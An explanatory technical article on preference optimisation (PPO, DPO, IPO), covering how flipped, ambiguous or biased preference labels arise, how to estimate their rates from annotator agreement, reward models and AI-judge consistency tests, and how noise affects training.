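# Preference optimisation with noisy labels and self-generated data

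## How a model is trained on preferences

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model using comparisons between responses. Before this, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model can now answer questions, but its training has contained little information about which of two fluent answers people would prefer. Comparisons supply that information, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge between two responses than to write an expert one.

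The older way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe as the de facto standard for aligning language models with human preferences. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers with a program and train on the results. They still usually train on preferences for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or humour.

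### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as better. This is the chosen response, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The labeller may be a person or another model.

Labellers disagree. OpenAI's InstructGPT project fine-tuned GPT-3 on human comparisons, and its trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A method that learns from such labels therefore needs a model of how they arise. Nearly all of them use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that one response beats another depends on the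 difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. The derivation of DPO below relies on this property. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, and the case for IPO starts from this fact.

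### The two-stage route: a reward model, then PPO

InstructGPT is the best-known example of the two-stage route. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. From these the team trained a reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Its loss on one pair is

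$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed label. Lowering the loss raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

The second stage changes the language model so that its responses score highly. In this setting the usual name for the model is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that chased the score alone could end up producing odd text with a high score and no merit. So the objective includes a charge for moving away from a frozen model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the supervised model that training started from:

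$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy gives all probability to the response with the highest reward, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the best policy is the reference itself (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, *Provably Robust DPO*, 2024). The right value depends on how trustworthy the reward model is. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 in general and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which benefited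 from a weaker penalty.

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer cannot directly differentiate this objective through the sampled text. The classic solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When applied to language, PPO treats each token as an action and each response as an episode.

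1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
3. A further network, the value function, predicts the reward that a partial response will go on to earn. Comparing the actual outcome with this prediction gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than predicted.
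4. The update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable, within a limit.

The limit is what "proximal" refers to. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\delta,\, 1+\delta)\, A_t\big)$$

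where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a good token that has already become 20% more probable earns nothing from a further rise, which removes the incentive to move far on the strength of one batch. The clip compares the policy with its own recent past, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference, and a run normally has both.

PPO takes a lot of compute because each run involves four networks (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function) and has to generate new text throughout.

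### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. To find it, write out the KL term, divide by $\beta$ and change the sign, which turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

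Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not involve $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words, the best policy is the reference with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's weight by $e$, about 2.7.

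Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn it round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\log Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a formula for the probability of a label that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two responses under two language models. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

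$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-probability that a response has gained over the reference model. The margin $m$ is the gain of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, all multiplied by $\beta$. A response's implicit reward is $\beta\, g(y)$, so the margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores.

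Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal policy even if human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward function exists. Real training runs use finite data and stop before reaching the optimum, so the two methods can produce different policies. In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better than PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO was probably adopted more because it needs less computation than because of this four-point difference.

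### What the gradient does

Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the policy's parameters gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, which equals the probability, under the policy's current implicit rewards, that the label would have been reversed. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the policy ranks a pair as the label does by a wide margin, the weight is near 0 and the pair hardly affects training any more. The weight is near 1 if the policy ranks the pair strongly against the label.

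Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight. However, the weight depends only on the disagreement between the model and the label, which a wrong label produces just as a difficult pair does.

### IPO: a squared loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to address a weakness in this scheme. If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that preference only with an infinite difference in reward, which outweighs any KL penalty. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

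Datasets commonly show unanimous preferences even where people disagree. If 80% of people would choose response A and the dataset holds a single vote on the pair, that vote will probably be for A, making the observed preference 100%. The same paper argues that the two-stage route suffers less from this because reward models underfit in practice, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

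The remedy comes from a more general objective, which is to maximise the average of $\Psi(P(y \text{ beats } y'))$ minus the usual KL penalty. Here $\Psi$ is an increasing function, $y$ is drawn from the policy, and $y'$ is drawn from the behaviour policy $\mu$, meaning the model or people that wrote the responses in the dataset. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the objective of RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper bound, and a rise in the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 counts for as much as a rise from 0.5 to about 0.91.

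IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, $\Psi(q) = q$, which cannot exceed 1. The optimum has the same form as before, with the average probability of beating a response from $\mu$ in the place of the reward. Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting gives

$$h(y,y') = \frac{P(y \text{ beats } \mu) - P(y' \text{ beats } \mu)}{\beta}$$

where $h$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$. The right-hand side never exceeds $1/\beta$. One can therefore train the policy by regression, with a squared error between the two sides. The true probabilities are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that replacing their difference with the recorded label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, changes the expected loss only by a constant. (The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from $\mu$.) Each pair counts twice, once in each order, and the two targets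 of $1/\beta$ and 0 average to the one in the final loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h(y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO sets the same target margin, 1/2, for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO therefore pushes too hard on pairs whose true difference is small and not hard enough on pairs where it is large.

To see the effect of the bound, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum puts all the probability on the first response at every value of $\beta$. IPO's optimum gives it $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 when $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this pattern by gradient descent on toy problems with three and four responses. They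 trained no language models, and they acknowledge that early stopping also reduces the overfitting, so their results show what each loss converges to but not how much the difference matters in an ordinary training run.

### One pair worked through

This example uses an invented pair of responses partway through training. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values of minus several dozen are ordinary.

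| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −52 | −44 |
| Log-probability under the current policy | −50 | −48 |
| Gain over the reference | +2 | −4 |

The difference in gains is $h = 2 - (-4) = 6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 0.6. The DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6) = 0.44$, down from 0.69 at the start of training, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.35$. Under the current policy, the rejected response is still about seven times as probable as the chosen one. The margin measures change relative to the reference, so a positive margin does not mean that the policy now favours the chosen response over the rejected one.

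If the labels are swapped and nothing else changes, the margin becomes −0.6, the loss 1.04 and the weight 0.65. The gradient from the same two texts is then almost twice as large as before and points in the opposite direction.

The weight also depends on $\beta$. At 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the original pair would have a margin of 3 and a weight of only 0.05, so it would have little further effect on training.

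For IPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the target for $h$ is 5. This pair has $h = 6$, so its loss is $(6-5)^2 = 1$ and the next update will reduce $h$. DPO will instead keep increasing $h$ in smaller and smaller steps.

### Where the responses come from, and when

In offline training, the dataset is fixed before training begins. DPO and IPO as described above are offline methods. Online training draws new responses from the policy during training. PPO is an online method, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that each iteration begins by collecting data with the current policy. Iterative training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the policy writes a batch of responses, a judge (a person, a reward model or a language model) labels them, and an offline method such as DPO trains the policy on the batch. The new policy then writes the next batch. The InstructGPT team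 described a similar loop for its reward model, with new comparisons collected on the current best policy, although most of its comparisons came from the supervised models.

Which model generated the responses is a separate question from when they were collected. Responses are on-policy if they came from the policy being trained, or a very recent version of it, and off-policy otherwise. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) uses separate notation for the policy being trained, the reference policy and the behaviour policy. In the standard DPO recipe, the supervised model serves as all three at the first step, so even a fixed dataset starts on-policy and becomes off-policy as the policy changes.

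Most developers would rather download an existing dataset than commission one, and the behaviour policy is then a different model from the one being trained, even at the start of training. If the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. This reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. In PPO, the policy generates the responses it trains on, but the reward model that scores them was trained on older responses.

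### Five faults in preference data

The derivations above assume that each label is drawn from the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, and they contain little about who wrote the responses. Real datasets differ from this in five ways, which need different treatment. The examples are invented.

The simplest labelling error is a random flip, in which a labeller means to choose one response but selects the other. For example, a labeller comparing a correct bread recipe with one that leaves out the flour might click the wrong button. The flip rate, written $\varepsilon$, is the probability that a label marks the worse response as the better one. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that this rate is below one half and the same for every pair, and they base a corrected loss on that assumption. The Bradley-Terry model already allows the worse response to be preferred sometimes, but the probability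 of this approaches zero as the gap in quality widens, whereas a misclick is equally likely however wide the gap is.

In a tie, neither response is clearly better. Suppose two thank-you notes differ only in their closing, "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". The labelling form has no option for "equal", so the labeller picks the note on the left. Neither choice is correct or incorrect, but the loss treats the pair like any other.

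Sometimes the chance that a label is flipped depends on the pair of responses being compared. For example, most labellers might miss an invalid step in one of two proofs of the same theorem, but rarely make mistakes on questions about capital cities. Their average flip rate over the dataset might be only 10%, with nearly all of the errors in the proofs.

Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a prompt might ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, and one response gives only the figure while the other gives it after three paragraphs on the history of thermometers. Labellers who mistake length for effort choose the longer response, both here and on hundreds of similar prompts. Random errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but these errors accumulate and teach the model that longer responses are better.

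The last fault can occur even when every label is correct. For example, a team might want to improve a small model that writes short, informal replies, but download pairs in which a much larger model wrote both responses as formal essays. The labels rank the essays accurately, but the small model would almost never write either one, so the comparisons provide little information about the replies it does write. Switching from DPO to PPO does not fix this by itself, since Choi and colleagues argue that the optimum of both online and offline methods depends on the behaviour policy.

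## Measuring how reliable the labels are

It is useful to know which of these faults a dataset has before training on it. Most datasets record only one label per pair, which is not enough to tell whether the label is right. The simplest check is to have a second person label a few hundred of the same pairs without seeing the first person's choices.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has a better response, and that two labellers each pick the worse one with probability $e$, independently of each other. They give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate at which they agree is

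$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Full agreement implies a flip rate of zero, and 50% agreement, which two people would reach on average by tossing coins, implies a flip rate of 50%. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs, which implies that each was wrong on about 16%. This is lower than their 27% disagreement rate because an error by either labeller alone causes a disagreement.

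How often annotators agree depends on what they are asked. The student annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. Under the formula, these agreement rates correspond to flip rates of 18% and 8%.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports 62.7% agreement between people, which converts to an individual flip rate of 25%. But the study compared one annotator with a reference label built from three others. If the reference was a majority vote of three equally error-prone people, it was more accurate than any one of them, so the same agreement implies an individual flip rate of about 29%. Annotators could also answer "equal", so two could differ without either choosing the worse response.

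The sample doesn't need to be large. If experts judge 16% of the labels in a sample of 400 pairs to be wrong, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points.

### Where the conversion fails

The formula assumes that every pair is equally easy to mislabel, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider unrealistic. If labellers never err on 80% of the pairs and guess on the other 20%, the true flip rate is 10%. Two labellers will agree on 90% of the pairs, so the formula estimates a flip rate of only about 5%. In general, agreement is higher than the formula predicts from the average flip rate, and the difference is twice the variance of the flip rate across pairs. Uneven difficulty therefore always makes the estimate too low.

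An error rate estimated from disagreement between annotators will also be too low if they make the same mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had models write responses of varying assertiveness and found that an assertive tone distorted how many factual errors annotators perceived. Two annotators who both trust a confident wrong answer will agree about it, and more votes from similar annotators will not expose the mistake.

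Shared blind spots are a particular concern with AI judges. The models that labelled data for *TaP* (2025) agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. If the models made errors independently, that would imply error rates of 5% or less, but they may have the same blind spots. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 yes-or-no criteria for answers to health questions. Any two of them agreed on 84% to 91% of the criteria, and the paper warns that even their majority vote is not ground truth.

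Differences in taste instead make the estimated flip rate too high. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Two labellers picked at random agree 58% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 30% because it counts every minority preference as an error.

### The claim that 20–40% of labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences often repeat that 20–40% of preference pairs are wrong. The figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, where Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected results from other papers instead of measuring it themselves. Their table has one entry for human labels, 19–37% on the MT-Bench benchmark, which they describe as noise in crowd workers' labels.

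That entry comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which measured agreement rather than error and used expert votes for MT-Bench. People agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as often. *Testing the Testers* (2025) gives the figure for people as 81%, which leaves 19% disagreement, the bottom of the range. The top of the range, 37%, would correspond to 63% agreement, presumably in a count that includes ties. If the formula above applies, disagreement of 19% and 37% means flip rates of about 11% and 25%, but the 25% is too high if ties caused some of the disagreement.

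The other entries compare AI judges or reward models with human labels. AI judges, for example, differed from people on 22–36% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. Such a figure mixes the model's errors with the people's. If the two err independently, at rates $e_m$ and $e_h$, they disagree at rate $d = e_m + e_h - 2e_m e_h$, so

$$e_m = \frac{d - e_h}{1 - 2e_h}$$

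If a judge disagrees with 30% of the labels in a dataset where 16% of the labels are flipped, the judge itself would be wrong about 21% of the time.

### Error, ambiguity and differences of taste in MultiPref

MultiPref keeps four separate labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, so researchers can investigate why annotators disagree. Two labels come from crowd workers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the labels are ties.

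Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs, leaving out those where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. The figure for HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five annotators per pair, was 24%. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded why people had disagreed, allowing several causes for one pair. The main ones were:

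| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Preferred length | 38% | 44% |
| Preferred format | 20% | 32% |
| Literary or aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Preferred technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Views on what is safe or acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| An error or defect in a response | 14% | 24% |

The first row is ambiguity, which a clearer prompt could remove. The next four are matters of taste. The row on safety includes conflicts of values, such as whether an assistant should suggest ways to discipline a pet physically. Only the last row concerns correctness, where some annotators may have missed an error or thought it unimportant. Multiplying its share by the share of diverging pairs gives about 5% of all pairs in MultiPref and 6% in HelpSteer2. These percentages are not flip rates, because the table has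 no row for misclicks, and errors that every annotator missed cause no disagreement. They are also approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes.

Expert re-labelling is the usual way to find errors that ordinary labellers share. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowd labels in MultiPref and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. The conversion formula would put their flip rate at about half, an absurd result that arises because a tie counts as a third answer. Jha therefore restricted the comparison to the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Over the whole dataset, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for breaking split votes, so an error rate from re-labelling means little without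 that rule.

Ranking the six models in MultiPref gave the same order with either group's labels. Averaging had cancelled most of the differences between the two sets of labels, so a stable ranking is not evidence that individual labels are reliable.

Experts are better than other annotators at judging whether a proof is valid, but not necessarily at judging how long an answer should be. Asking them separately whether each response is correct and which one they prefer is more informative than asking for a single overall judgment.

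Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) model careless labelling and ambiguity separately in *PORT*. Only careless errors stay common when one response is clearly better, so mixing a few pairs with an obvious winner into the normal work can tell the two apart. Jha found that disagreement in MultiPref stayed between 48% and 51% as the gap in quality varied. However, that gap was between the average quality of the two models that produced the responses, which is a poor guide to how close any particular pair is.

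Showing an annotator the same pair again some days later can separate taste from inattention. Someone with unusual tastes will repeat the choice, while someone who guessed will often choose differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a looser version of this test, which compares an annotator's scores on similar prompts. The typical annotator in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by their participants, gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the prompts.

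### Checking labels with reward models

Reward models can score a whole dataset, while people can re-label only a sample of it. A common approach is to train several reward models on different parts of the data and score each pair only with models that did not train on it. The label is suspect if all of these models favour the rejected response. If they disagree, the two responses are probably similar in quality.

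Even a single reward model can help identify wrong labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model's predictions contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. Reversing those labels increased DPO's improvement over the supervised model. *RLTHF* concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, though some of the original labels may have been right.

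Estimates of this kind vary a lot with the method. In the table compiled by Gao and colleagues, the disagreement rate of AI judges on HH-RLHF is 28–30%. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate 39% using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab also flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback (whose labels come from a language model) and 48% of SHP, a dataset built from human preferences.

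The SHP figure cannot be a rate of random flips. If 48% of labels were flipped at random, no model could match more than 52% of the labels it had not seen, but Gao and colleagues report a reward model that matches about 74%. The figure may be so high because Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate item with its own label, so a good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled.

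By the same reasoning, if a model matches a fraction $a$ of the held-out labels in any dataset, random flips can affect at most a fraction $1-a$ of them.

A reward model can check labels only on data that resembles its training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, collecting new preference labels as it went. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the labels in the newest batch of recorded conversations from that period, but only 56–58% in the next three batches. On conversations that annotators held live with the chat model, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%, no better than guessing.

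Preference models from October and November showed similar drops in accuracy on later data. Annotation guidelines changed little over this period, so new instructions probably do not explain the drops. Training on each new batch restored accuracy on that batch with little loss on the old ones. If Meta had used the September model to check the labels on December's live conversations, its predictions would have contradicted almost half of them, however accurate the labels were.

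### Consistency tests for AI judges

If the judge is a language model, repeated labels cost little. The most useful test is to swap the order of the two responses. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines position consistency as how often the judge chooses the same response after the swap.

Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of answers sampled from the same model. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately similar, and these judges are now old. But Jha found that three open-weight judges still reversed their choice on 24%, 25% and 45% of MultiPref pairs. When one response is better and a judge reverses its choice, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. If responses are shown in random order, the judge's error rate on such pairs is at least half its reversal rate. For Jha's three judges, that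 minimum is between 12% and 22% if ties are rare.

Repeating an identical query measures only how much the verdict varies by chance. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* asked each judge three times and took the majority verdict. Majority voting reduces random variation but not bias, because a judge that always picks the first response will give the same verdict on every repeat and still fail every test that swaps the order of the responses.

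Small changes to the prompt also need testing. When Jha asked one judge for a bare answer token instead of a structured JSON object, its verdict stayed the same on only 47% of 500 pairs, and nearly all of the reversals went in one direction. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% by adding examples to the prompt, but they caution that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy. The labels must therefore still be compared with human labels, and the result depends on which humans provide them. All three of Jha's judges agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

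### Acting on the results

A moderate rate of random label flips is often tolerable. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models performed about as well until 30–40% of their labels were flipped. Gao and colleagues tested DPO on a 770-million-parameter model and found that raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20–30 points once it passed 40%. Xu and colleagues cite only the steeper loss and don't mention that it applies to very noisy data. These results don't show that systematic errors are as tolerable as random ones.

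The cause of the disagreement matters more than its overall rate:

| Finding | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers disagree even on pairs with an obvious winner | Careless work or unclear instructions | Fix the instructions, and use the measured flip rate to choose a loss |
| Labellers disagree mostly on close pairs | Ambiguity | Let labellers record ties, and give those pairs little or no weight |
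| Each labeller is consistent, but they differ from one another | Taste or values | Decide whose preferences the model should follow, and leave the labels unflipped |
| Labellers agree, but experts find factual errors | A shared bias | Look for what the errors have in common, such as length or a confident tone |
| Several reward models dispute the same label | An error in that label, or in all the models | Have a person check the pair |
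| An AI judge changes its answer when the order changes | Position bias | Query both orders and treat reversals as ties |
| An old reward model does badly on a new batch | Shifted data | Label a fresh sample and retrain the reward model |

If the budget covers only a few repeated labels, most of them should go to the evaluation set. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair and compared preference models before and after training. Measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy was 59% before training and 59–60% after. On pairs where all three people agreed, it rose from 67% to 71%, so noisy evaluation labels had hidden most of the improvement. Noisy training labels did little damage, since models trained on single labels did about as well as models trained only on unanimous ones. The labels concerned how engaging a reply was, and Nie and colleagues caution that factual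 tasks may need stricter agreement.

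## Choosing a loss when labels are flipped at random

If the checks above point to careless labelling, the simplest model is one flip rate $\varepsilon$ for every pair. Random flips shrink the margins and destroy information. A different loss can correct the margins, but only more data can replace the lost information.

### What flips do to the margins

Suppose that there are unlimited labels, and that people prefer response A to response B with probability $p$. Some labels favour A correctly and others favour it because of a flip, so the probability that a recorded label favours A is

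$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Flipping each label at random with probability $\varepsilon$ shrinks the preference probability's distance from one half by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$. As long as the flip rate is below 50%, most labels still favour the response that most people prefer.

DPO fits a margin equal to the log-odds of the recorded probability. With 20% flips, the fitted margins change as follows:

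| True preference | Recorded preference | Margin without flips | Margin with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The clearest preferences lose the most, because the recorded preference can never exceed 0.8, whose log-odds are 1.39.

The effect on the policy is mild. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2.20 means the better response has gained 22 units of log-probability over the worse one, compared with 10.5 units for a margin of 1.05. If the two responses were equally likely under the reference policy, either trained policy would almost never write the worse one. The flips act much like a larger $\beta$, keeping the policy closer to the reference without changing which response it favours.

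Three or more responses complicate this. Suppose A beats B and B beats C by a margin of 2 each, so A should beat C by 4. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks these margins to 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No set of rewards can reproduce all three, because the first two add up to 1.97 and the third is 1.32. DPO then fits a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Random flips have a simpler effect on IPO because its optimum depends on win probabilities instead of log-odds. Flipping labels with probability $\varepsilon$ shrinks the differences between those probabilities by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, for every pair. The optimum is therefore the same as for clean labels with $\beta$ divided by $1-2\varepsilon$.

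### How much more data noisy labels require

Real datasets are finite, and the harm there is greater. Score each label as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. Flips multiply the average score by $1-2\varepsilon$, while the scatter of individual labels around the average stays as large as before or grows. The number of labels needed to detect a signal rises with the inverse square of its size, so noisy data must be larger than clean data by a factor of about

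$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for robust DPO, a corrected loss described below. The factor is the number of pairs that guarantees a given gap to the optimal policy when labels are flipped, divided by the number DPO needs when they are not. Their proof assumes that the policy is a simple function of fixed features and that the responses in the dataset vary enough to cover those features.

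| Flip rate | Pairs needed for each clean pair | Clean pairs that 10,000 noisy pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 | 400 |
| 45% | 100 | 100 |

The steep rise above 30% may explain why Gao and colleagues found DPO fairly tolerant of noise below that rate and much less so above 40%.

The factor is accurate for close pairs but too low for clear ones, where clean labels hardly vary and flips add most of the scatter. With 20% of labels flipped, estimating a true preference of 0.9 takes 5.9 times as many labels as it would with clean labels to reach the same precision, compared with 2.8 times for a close pair.

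The formula also helps with budgeting. Taking the majority of three independent labels would reduce a 20% flip rate to 10.4%, and the number of pairs needed from 2.8 to 1.6 times the number needed with clean labels. But each pair would then need three labels, so unless new responses are expensive, the money is better spent on single labels for more pairs.

A different analysis arrives at the same inverse square. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) after a limited number of training steps instead of at the optimum. In their model, prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, and the right answer is one token for the first cluster and another token for the second. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model ranks nearly all unseen pairs correctly,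 provided that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

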